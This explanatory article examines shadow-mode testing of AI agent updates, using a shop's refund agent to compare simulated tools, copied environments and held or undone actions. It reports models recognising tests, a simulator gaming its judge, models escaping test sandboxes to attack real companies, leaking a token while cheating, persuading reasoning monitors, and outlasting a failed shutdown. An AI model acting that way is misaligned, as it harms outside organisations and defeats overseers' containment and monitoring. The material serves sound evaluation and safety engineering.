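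Most of OpenAI's aids wouldn't help here. The incumbent's trajectory contains no refund request, and the copied database, like the original, has no record of the earlier refund. Past calls could make matters worse because most refunds succeed, so the simulator would be more likely to predict success. Read-only access to the provider's records is the only aid that would reveal the earlier refund.

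*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that the original trajectory is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. This limitation matters because the simulator has to invent replies mainly after the two trajectories diverge.

The coding experiment also tested outcomes by running GPT-5.4 with simulated tools on its own earlier work. Its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the error bars according to OpenAI. This is better evidence than the judge's choices because it concerns what the agent did. But it is the easiest case for the simulator, since a model repeating its own work will make many of the same calls. The paper gives only forecasts for GPT-5.5, the case that resembles an update.

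### Checking simulated replies against real ones

A more demanding test compares each simulated reply with the real tool's reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two models that the Qwen team trained specifically to simulate tools, websites and computers, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. On 2,170 test cases with known replies, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. These scores are a grader's marks for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, not percentages of correct replies. Factual accuracy scored lowest.

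The team also tried rewarding the simulator whenever a judge thought its reply could have come from a real system, but training barely progressed. When a simulated reply was almost identical to the real one, the judge's choice between them was arbitrary, so the reward carried little information.

During training, the simulator also learned to raise its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which didn't make the reply more accurate. The team reduced this by basing part of the reward on programs that check the answer. A shop that tunes its simulator with a model as judge could end up with the same bias towards reporting that a refund succeeded.

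A simulator also has to track what each call changes, so that a later lookup reflects the refund. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and every resulting change. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time on average when a call changed nothing, but they got the whole state right in only 10–23% of cases when it changed something. No model got more than 12% right when a call made five or more changes, as a refund might by changing the order's status, the refunded amount, the date, the shop's balance and the customer's refund count.

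When a case had at least three changes and the state was wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time. The candidate could later find the order unpaid and request a second refund, as it could with a placeholder that always reports success.

The test was strict in that it required an exact match, even for timestamps that a model can't know without running the code, and the main results come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. But it also gave the models the tool's code and full database, which a payment provider won't give the shop. One remedy is to have an ordinary program track the state and use a model only for free text.

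*MCP-Persona* (2026) goes further and has a model write the whole simulated tool as a program. The researchers first made valid calls to real services through test accounts, then had a model produce faulty ones with missing fields, impossible values or contradictory settings, and recorded every reply. A language model turned these records into code. They tested the result on 50 real calls to Lark, a workplace collaboration platform, half of which had succeeded:

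| Simulator | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as failures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from documentation only | 8 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 58% |
| Built from recorded calls | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 94% |

The gain came partly from deliberately recording failures, because documentation seldom lists every reason for a refusal. Fifty calls to one service are a small sample, and the researchers restored the correct starting state before each call. The shop couldn't do that for this morning's unrecorded refund. It could still run the same check with little effort: hide the results of old refund requests, have the simulator predict them, and count how many real refusals it predicted as successes.

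Simulation can also produce refusals on demand. Qwen-AgentWorld accepts instructions such as "make the installation fail because the disk is full". The shop could have its simulator refuse one refund in ten and see how the candidate reacts. This would reveal the voucher habit within a few dozen cases. To estimate what the habit would cost, the shop would have to weight those cases by how often the provider really refuses.

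When the candidate writes to the customer, her replies have to be simulated too. *ARGUS* (2026) examined conversations in which an agent had succeeded with a simulated user. With existing simulators, the user broke the rules of the simulation in 48–61% of these successes, for instance by revealing key information too early or giving in when the agent struggled. ARGUS reduced this share to 34%. If the simulated customer signed every statement at once, the overcautious candidate would look harmless.

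### Whether the candidate notices

A candidate that detects the simulation might be careless with refunds because no money moves, or unusually careful because its actions might be graded.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. Separate copies of the model read finished conversations and classified them as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for any thoughts about oversight.

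| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Traditional tests were mostly recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. Real conversations lack those cues, and so do shadow-mode cases, because they come from real customers. But these figures are for ChatGPT conversations with one new response, so they don't show whether an agent would notice invented tool replies.

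Tool replies may well affect how often a model suspects it is being tested. In the discussion under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that models tend to mention a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real use and simulation. The commenter thinks this is why simulated runs without simulated tools show less suspicion than real ones. If so, a suspicion rate below the real one can be a sign that too little goes wrong in the simulation. A simulator that loses track of refunds it has already reported would push the rate too high.

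Newer studies suggest that models can recognise tests more often than they mention them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activations of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, and scored above 0.7 on the same scale. Both results mean that when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, this is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed it. Neither result shows that a model acts on the difference.

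Li and colleagues also found that how real a transcript seems depends on which model wrote it. In one experiment, all the judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect remained even when another model regenerated as many as the last nine messages. In a shadow run with resets, the candidate reads a history the incumbent wrote, so switching between model families could change the measured suspicion even if the simulator stayed the same.

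The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks from the institute's everyday use of a coding agent and runs them in a test environment to find out whether the task or the environment makes a model suspicious. If a model becomes suspicious in the test but not in everyday use, the environment is the likely cause.

Suspecting a simulation may make a model behave worse or better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test, after wrongly reasoning that the people involved were simulated. In follow-up runs with simulated tools, a later model, Opus 5.5, stopped attacking. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these runs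 because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The tasks that made it suspicious may have differed in other ways. In one of them, the model considered that refusing might be the correct answer but went ahead anyway. If suspicion makes models safer, a shadow run will understate the risk of promoting them.

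The shop can check for this by running the incumbent in the simulator and comparing how often its reasoning mentions being tested there and in live work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison between safety tests and deployment traffic. A higher rate in the simulator would mean that something in the simulated replies reveals the simulation. Equal rates would be less conclusive and would apply only to the incumbent, since a newer candidate may be better at noticing.

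## Giving the candidate its own copy of the environment

A simulator without a database doesn't reliably keep track of a refund. If the operator gives the candidate a private copy of the environment, many of its calls can actually run. When the candidate marks an order "refunded", the change stays in the copy, and its next lookup shows the new status. The operator discards all the changes by deleting the copy. For any state that the operator can copy, this satisfies the first premise and provides real results after the two versions diverge.

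### Copying files, programs and databases

Duplicating a large environment for every case would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write. The original and the copy share their data, and the system duplicates only the parts that change. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe a file system called BranchFS that does this for a folder of files:

1. BranchFS creates an empty layer for the agent's copy, or branch.
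2. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies that file into the layer and makes the change there.
3. When the agent reads a file, BranchFS looks in the layer first and then in the original folder.
4. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in the layer that hides the original.
5. To discard the agent's work, the operator deletes the layer.

BranchFS created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and discarded 1 MB of changes in 0.9 milliseconds. It read files at 19% of normal speed in its basic mode and 82% in a faster mode. None of this should delay an agent much, since the agent waits between a tenth of a second and ten seconds for each response from its model.

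BranchFS is meant for agents that try several solutions at once and keep one. Two of its rules are awkward for shadow mode. The original folder becomes read-only while branches exist, so the incumbent couldn't keep working there. If the incumbent worked in its own branch instead, merging that branch into the original would invalidate the candidate's branch. The operator would have to delay the merge until the candidate finished, or start the candidate from a separate snapshot.

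File copies also leave out running programs, such as a web server that the agent has started. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies an entire running container, which is an isolated package of programs and files, along with its memory and network state. Other systems save a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured how long two of these take and compared them with copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier actions:

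| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, run on the researchers' own machines | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Copy files and repeat earlier actions | No running programs saved | 14.2 s |

Copying files took only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Most of the rest was spent restarting the agent and repeating its actions. DeltaBox's own fastest method takes 1.86 milliseconds. A shadow run needs only one copy per case, so a delay of a second is tolerable. Speed matters more if the shop wants to continue from the same step many times, as Canale and Soulis did to measure the effect of a single action.

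Databases need their own form of branching. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, including Neon and Dolt. Neon keeps a log of every change, so a branch can begin as a marker at one point in the log and share all unchanged data with the original. Dolt divides data into pieces identified by their content, and branches that contain the same piece share one stored copy.

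Neon reads and writes at nearly normal speed in a branch, but takes 25 times as long as Dolt to create one and 1,500 times as long to switch between them. Dolt's reads become 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulate. A refund case needs one branch and a few changes, so Neon's slow start would probably be less of a problem for the shop than Dolt's slow reads. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), which summarises the same benchmark, reports that many systems needed seconds or minutes to provide a branch, which is acceptable once per case but not before every tool call.

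The benchmark had no other users on the database, so it doesn't show whether a candidate's branch would slow down a live shop. The copies also have to match each other. If the shop copies its orders at 10:00 and its customer messages at 10:01, the candidate may read a customer's thanks for a refund that doesn't appear in its copy of the order. *Chronos* (2026) addresses this by branching several data stores together.

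### A coding agent in a copied repository

Copying works best for an agent that repairs software, because the code and its tests are usually in files that the operator controls. Suppose the shop's website displays delivery dates incorrectly, and two versions of a coding agent have to repair it:

1. The operator takes a snapshot of the repository, the installed packages and a small test database, and makes a copy for each version.
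2. The incumbent changes the function that displays dates. The candidate changes the database query that fetches them, so the two have diverged.
3. Each version runs the tests in its own copy. The incumbent's tests pass. The candidate's fail, and it reads the error, corrects the query and runs them again.
4. The operator runs a further set of tests on both copies, merges the incumbent's change into the real repository and deletes the candidate's copy.

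If the operator had reused the incumbent's results, the candidate would have received a passing test for code it hadn't written. In its own copy, it gets the error it would have got if it had been in charge, and the operator can see how well it recovers. The operator can also use the final tests to judge the two repairs instead of comparing how similar they are.

The copy has to include everything the agent can change. Wang and Zheng point out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes snapshots of individual files, which don't capture changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package. BranchFS covers those changes, but a link inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere on the computer, and an agent that follows the link reaches the real file.

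Even a coding agent takes some actions that reach systems outside the copy. It may upload its work to a server that colleagues use, or run a test that contacts a live service. Deleting a BranchFS branch doesn't undo anything the agent sent over the network, so the operator has to block or redirect those calls.

### The refund agent in a copied shop

The shop can copy its order database just as easily, but this covers only part of the refund. Suppose again that the incumbent offers replacement headphones and the candidate wants to refund 80 euros:

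1. The operator creates a branch of the order database at the start of the case. The candidate looks up the order there and sees the real record.
2. The candidate calls the refund tool, which asks the payment provider to move the money. The operator has to stop this request at the edge of the copy.
3. A simulator or the provider's test account supplies the reply. If it reports success, the tool writes "refunded" into the branch.
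4. The candidate looks up the order again and sees its own refund. It emails the customer, and the operator diverts the message to a test inbox.

The copy solves two problems of live read-only access. The candidate no longer sees the incumbent's refund, and its own refund now updates the record, so it doesn't request a second one. But the provider's reply is still simulated. A test account can check the format of the request, but its reply wouldn't reflect a refund that an employee had made on the real order that morning.

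*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that can save and restore agents, has the same limit. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not change the state of outside providers, and the runtime keeps its record of past external effects.

The customer is even harder to replace, because the shop can't restore her to an earlier state or ask her to answer two versions of the same conversation.

### Copies that grow old

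The original environment keeps changing after the operator copies it. Suppose the shop makes the copy at 10:00 and the carrier finds the parcel at 10:20. The incumbent tells the customer that her headphones are on the way, while the candidate still sees the parcel listed as lost and refunds her. The log then shows a disagreement caused by the outdated copy rather than by either version.

Creating a new branch for each case shortens the delay, but a case can last for days if the customer is slow to answer. The operator could forward new changes from the live database to the branch, including the carrier's update but not the incumbent's refund. Forwarding everything would bring back the timing problem that the copy solved. Choosing which changes to forward requires a record of who made each one, but some changes made by other people are indirect results of the incumbent's actions, such as a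 warehouse worker packing the replacement it ordered.

### Secrets in the copy

A copy of the order database contains customers' names, addresses and purchases, so the shop has to protect it as carefully as the original. If a customer asks for her data to be deleted, the shop also has to find the branches that still contain it. The shop could replace names and addresses with invented ones, as long as it uses the same replacements for each customer everywhere. Otherwise the candidate might refuse a refund because the name on the order didn't match the name in the chat.

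Passwords and access keys are more dangerous, because the systems that accept them are outside the copy. A copied container may include the key that authorises real refunds, and the payment provider can't tell whether a request with a valid key comes from the original or the copy. The candidate should therefore have its own keys, which work only with test services. *Agent libOS* takes a similar precaution when it copies a running agent. It rechecks the agent's permissions, drops any that have expired or been revoked, and gives the copy a reduced set.

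An agent can also leak a key from its environment. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had published a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). After such a leak, the shop would still have to cancel the key even if it deleted its copy of the environment.

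### Tests that reached real systems

In several incidents in 2026, a test environment was less isolated than its operators believed. These incidents happened in tests and training, mostly during exercises in attacking computer systems, and none was a shadow run of an update.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model deleted records at a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Ending the tests couldn't restore the records or remove the package from those systems.

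One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August because its first search had missed some of the runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic has notified the organisations affected, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also faults the models for dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet.

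Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported one at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that a Google model entered the systems of three companies.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that testers deliberately gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents went beyond the task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. A shadow run that lets the candidate search the live web has the same weakness, because only the candidate's judgement prevents it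 from making harmful requests.

### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

OpenAI had two failures in three months. In one, during a security test in July, its models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), traces this failure to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate used the service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. A coding agent in a shadow run also needs packages, so its operator may well create a similar opening.

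OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter rules in August, after a two-week pause in some training. Under these rules, no single failure of a program or service may open a path to the internet. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

On 20 September, a research model got out again through a gap in the filter for internet name lookups and asked an outside chatbot a question. It was working on a research question, so models can get out during tasks other than security exercises. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

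OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the current rules, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and the Japanese report describe in more detail:

- Models train without live internet access. A restricted environment, a virtual machine and a network barrier each limit what they can reach.
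- Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to break out, so that staff can close the gaps they find.
- Monitors cover all activity by the most capable research models. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and if Control Room fails, the output stops.

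OpenAI doesn't claim that these environments are impossible to escape. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among its test findings. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

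### Checking the boundary of a shadow run

A refund agent is much less likely to attack anyone than the models in Anthropic's incidents were. Anthropic considers that behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models in those tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

But the first premise can fail even if the candidate does nothing wrong. Suppose the copied container still has the live address and password of the shop's email service. The candidate writes a reasonable email, the tool sends it, and the customer receives two answers to her complaint. The operator's log wrongly lists the candidate's email as discarded, because the boundary around the copy failed to stop it from being sent.

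The shop should therefore test the boundary before the run. For example, the shop can try to reach the payment provider, the email service and an ordinary website from inside the copy, and confirm that every attempt fails. The block on these connections should be outside the container, so that neither a mistake in the copied settings nor an action by the candidate can remove it. A second, independent block would protect customers if the first one failed.

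During the run, the shop shouldn't rely only on the candidate's own account of its actions. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident with the software package because the model's arguments led them to classify the environment as simulated. The payment provider's records are better evidence. If the incumbent made 40 refunds in a day and the provider lists 41, the shop should stop the shadow run until it finds out who made the extra one.

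## Holding back or undoing actions when the versions disagree

A sealed copy keeps the candidate's refunds away from customers, but the incumbent's refunds are real, and the incumbent makes mistakes too. The fourth premise is that the shop can safely wait until the incumbent has acted to find out that the versions disagree. That is often true of a web page, which the shop can correct at the next visit, but by the time the shop notices a wrong refund, the money has left its account.

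### A wrong refund before and after commit

Suppose the customer whose headphones never came also bought a laptop for 800 euros, which arrived safely. The incumbent mixes up the two orders and refunds the laptop, while the candidate requests 80 euros for the headphones. The outcome depends on whether the shop compares the two requests before or after the refund commits, which here means the moment the money moves:

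| Time | Comparison after commit | Comparison before commit |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The incumbent requests 800 euros and the provider pays. | The incumbent requests 800 euros and the shop's software holds the request. |
| 10:00:10 | The incumbent emails the customer that 800 euros are on their way. | The incumbent waits. |
| 10:00:30 | The candidate requests 80 euros, and the software logs the request. | The candidate requests 80 euros. The software finds the mismatch and alerts an employee. |
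| 10:15 | The next batch of comparisons triggers an alarm. | The employee reads the case and releases a refund of 80 euros. |
| 10:30 | An employee reads the alarm. The customer has 800 euros and an email confirming it. | The customer has the right refund, a quarter of an hour late. |

Groš and colleagues' proxy compares responses after the client has received one. More frequent comparisons wouldn't have saved the 800 euros, because the provider had paid before the candidate made its request.

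A late alarm does no damage when the candidate is at fault, since nobody carried out its request. The fourth premise therefore holds if the shop only wants to find the candidate's faults. It fails if the shop also expects the comparison to protect customers from the version in charge. After promotion, the new version's mistakes reach customers, and the shop is more tempted to expect this protection if the old version keeps running as a check on the new one, as it does in Mvedsua.

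### Giving the candidate a veto

To compare the versions before committing an action, the shop has to make the incumbent wait until the candidate agrees. This gives the candidate a veto over refunds. The candidate is then no longer in shadow mode, because its output affects whether and when a customer gets her money. The delay also changes the incumbent's histories, since a customer may write again to ask where her refund is, which she would not have done without the test.

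The candidate may never make a matching request, because its run has diverged from the live agent's. The shop can avoid this by resetting the candidate to the live agent's state just before the refund. The candidate then has to generate only one response, so the delay is short if the versions agree. The shop also needs a rule for when the candidate doesn't respond. Releasing the refund after a minute would let it go out unchecked whenever the candidate is slow, but holding it indefinitely would let a crashed candidate block all the shop's refunds.

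False alarms are probably a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the incumbent makes 10,000 refunds, of which 50 are wrong. The candidate disagrees with 40 of those 50, and also with 5% of the 9,950 correct ones. Employees must then review about 538 cases to find 40 mistakes. At five minutes per case, that takes about 45 hours, or a little over an hour for each wrong refund they stop. An hour's work is worthwhile to stop a wrong refund of 720 euros but not one of 8 euros, so the shop should hold only large refunds. It can also reduce false alarms by comparing only the order number and the amount, and ignoring the stated reason.

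In this example, ten wrong refunds go out because both versions propose them. Groš and colleagues argue that applications written by different teams seldom have bugs in the same places, and they suggest running two such applications side by side to detect attacks. Comparing an agent with its update is a much weaker check, because the two versions usually share tools, records and most of their instructions. If the carrier wrongly reports a parcel as lost, both will refund it. A candidate that differs from the incumbent by one line of instructions will seldom disagree with it. A model from another company may catch more mistakes, but it will probably also raise more false alarms.

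In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how a veto affects an agent's ordinary work. Their veto is a fixed rule instead of a second agent, and it blocks any call that changes data unless a hand-written list contains a way to undo the call that scores at least 0.80 out of 1. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Task completion scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on the airline tasks, but the much stronger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks.

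These scores don't measure how much harm the veto prevented, which may justify some of the lost points. The pattern is also only suggestive, since it comes from six models. Still, a veto seems to help most when the agent is often wrong, and a shop would probably not have left such an agent in charge of refunds.

### When the update repairs a dangerous fault

When an update is a safety fix, shadow mode leaves the faulty version in control until the test ends. This is the normal case for Groš and colleagues, who designed their method for security patches. Attackers can go on exploiting the unpatched vulnerability during the test.

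Suppose the refund agent is known to pay anyone who pastes a made-up approval from a manager into the chat. The candidate refuses these requests. If three people a day use the trick to get 80 euros each, a shadow run of 30 days costs the shop 7,200 euros. The log records 90 disagreements, and the candidate is right in all of them. A longer run gives the shop more evidence about the candidate, but the fraud continues in the meantime.

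When a patch fixes a bug, the old version's response contains the error, but nobody fully trusts the new version yet. Groš and colleagues leave the choice between the two responses to the users, who know the application. A web server has to send the client a response, but a shop can often delay a refund without choosing either version's action.

The shop could therefore give the candidate a narrow veto, holding a refund whenever the candidate refuses it because of a suspicious approval and ignoring its other decisions. The candidate could then block one type of payment but never make any. If the fix is faulty, an honest customer waits for an employee to read her case, which is much less serious than a month of fraud. The shop could also switch off refunds above a certain amount until the test ends.

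Waiting isn't always safe, though. If a bank's update makes its agent quicker to block stolen cards, a thief can keep spending while the bank delays the block. In an industrial control system, withholding a command to close a valve could be as dangerous as sending a wrong one. In such cases the operator has to choose which version to follow, and a long test of an urgent fix may do more harm than a short one.

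### How Cordon holds actions in a queue

Systems with real actions have long held them back until a transaction commits, as Gray described. *Cordon* applies the idea to agents. It treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it runs and assigns it to the current task.
2. It applies local changes, such as edited or deleted files, to a private view of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes there, but nobody else does. The paper calls this view "shadow state", which has nothing to do with shadow mode.
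3. It puts messages and requests to outside services in a queue. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it draws on and an idempotency key.
4. It checks the local changes and the queue together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
5. If they pass, it copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the queue. If they fail, it discards both. It can also hold a particular action for a person to approve.

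Checking the whole task catches problems that no single call reveals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and sends the summary to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may give away the key.

The researchers built 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Existing defences, adapted for the test, stopped 14 in time, missed 26 and detected the other 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. However, the researchers designed both Cordon and the workflows, and they chose risks that develop over several steps, which Cordon is meant to catch. The result shows that the mechanism works as intended, but it is weaker evidence of how Cordon handles risks that its policy doesn't anticipate.

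Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a standard version-control tool, took about 11 milliseconds and left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and the agent could not resume in any trial. Approvals slowed the agent more than the rollback did. In a test where every request was approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

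*Cordon* checks whether the agent may take an action, not whether two versions agree. The incumbent is allowed to refund a laptop, so to catch the 800-euro mistake, the shop would have to add a check that compares the incumbent's queue with the candidate's. Comparing whole queues would avoid false alarms over the order in which the versions looked things up, but it would still let the candidate block the incumbent's actions, with all the drawbacks that brings.

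Cordon can't recall an action after releasing it, and it can't contain a tool's hidden side effects.

### When the next step needs the real reply

A queued action has no result yet, so holding an action is difficult when the agent needs its result to continue. The refund agent can't quote a confirmation number in its email while the refund is still in the queue. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes an agent that books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and has to secure the flight before it can settle the hotel dates.

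If the agent only needs to copy the result of a held-back action, the software can fill it in later. For example, the agent can write an email with a gap where the number belongs, and the software completes the email after the provider has paid the refund. This doesn't work if the provider's reply changes what the agent should do. If the provider refuses the refund, for instance, the customer needs a different email.

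The shop could also let the agent continue with a simulated success. Later, the software would release the refund before the email and wait for the provider's real reply. If the provider accepts, the software sends the email with the real number. If the provider refuses, the software discards the email and the agent continues from the refusal. This works when the held action usually succeeds and the later steps are still in the queue or in a private copy.

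Otherwise the shop has to commit the task in stages. It checks and releases the refund, gives the agent the reply and then checks the email. But if the versions disagree about the email, or the candidate finds only then that the refund was for the wrong order, the shop has already paid the refund.

### Sagas

When a task commits in stages, a later step can fail after earlier ones have taken effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987 to handle this in databases. As Chang and Geng describe it, a saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits on its own. Every step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ, a later action meant to cancel it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

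For the trip to Germany, the steps are the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight. If no return flight is available, the system cancels the earlier bookings in reverse order. Chang and Geng define a successful compensation as a return to the original state, but in their own example the airline charges a cancellation fee, so the traveller ends up with less money than before. Unlike a transaction that holds everything until the end, a saga also lets other people see the intermediate steps, so a hotel may have turned away another guest before the booking was cancelled.

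SagaLLM has language models plan the task and pair each step with a compensating action. It records which steps depend on which, and uses separate models to check the plan. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on scheduling problems, with models that are now old. In one, a delayed flight disrupted a family's plans for Thanksgiving dinner, and Claude 3.7's revised schedule left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM handles this by keeping the constraints in a separate record. These tests measure the quality of a plan and provide little evidence about whether an agent can cancel a real booking.

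*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves recovery to ordinary software instead of the agent. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it and then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log, compensates every completed call and reports what it has done to the agent. It finds which tool cancels which from the developer's settings or the tool's description, and otherwise uses a language model to work this out.

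They compared RAC with three alternatives on tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, but the breakdown is permanent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

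The flight task is the closest to the shop's problem because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. These runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stronger GPT-5.4, none of the four systems completed the flight task in any of its three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. Still, the results suggest that a stronger model won't necessarily undo its own actions when it should.

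SagaLLM also kept making new plans in an extra test without limits on the permanent breakdown, and it ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. If each of those had been a real cancellation, the recovery would have been far worse than the original failure.

### Refusing actions that have no undo

A serious gap in RAC is that it assumes a tool call had no side effects whenever it finds no way to compensate for the call. Perera and colleagues defend this by arguing that stopping the agent after a print command, because it has no "unprint" command, would disrupt a lot of harmless work. But by the same rule, RAC also assumes that sending an email has no side effects.

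Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice in STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS rejects any action it can't undo and, where possible, replaces it with a reversible one. For example, if an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and measures the fault's severity from alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. It then carries out up to 20 commands and measures again. It keeps the changes if the fault is no worse than before and reverses them otherwise. In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before bringing it down to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the recorded state. On two benchmarks, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair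 problems as earlier agents.

Similar agents already work in production, though *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cautions that every production report comes from the company that built the agent. STRATUS also relies on conditions that the shop doesn't meet: only one agent may change the system at a time, and undoing must restore the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains impractical when an action involves outside systems.

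All three systems start undoing actions when something visibly goes wrong. The 800-euro refund produces no error message or alert, so the shop would have to use the disagreement with the candidate as the trigger and decide which version was right before undoing anything.

### Undoing a refund, an email and a deletion

By 10:30, the customer has 800 euros and an email that confirms the amount. Suppose the incumbent also deleted her headphones order by mistake. The shop can try to compensate for each action, with different results:

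| Action | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 800 euros instead of 80 | Ask the customer to return 720 euros | A loss if she refuses or has spent the money |
| Email confirming 800 euros | Send a correction | She has read the first email and may have relied on it |
| Deletion of the order record | Restore the record from a backup | Nothing, if the copy is complete and nobody needed the record meanwhile |

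Kang and colleagues grade actions similarly. An action with an exact inverse can score close to 1, one that can only be partly compensated loses points for whatever isn't recovered, and one with an outside effect, such as an email, scores zero. A sequence is only as reversible as its least reversible step, so the shop's case scores zero even if the customer returns the money.

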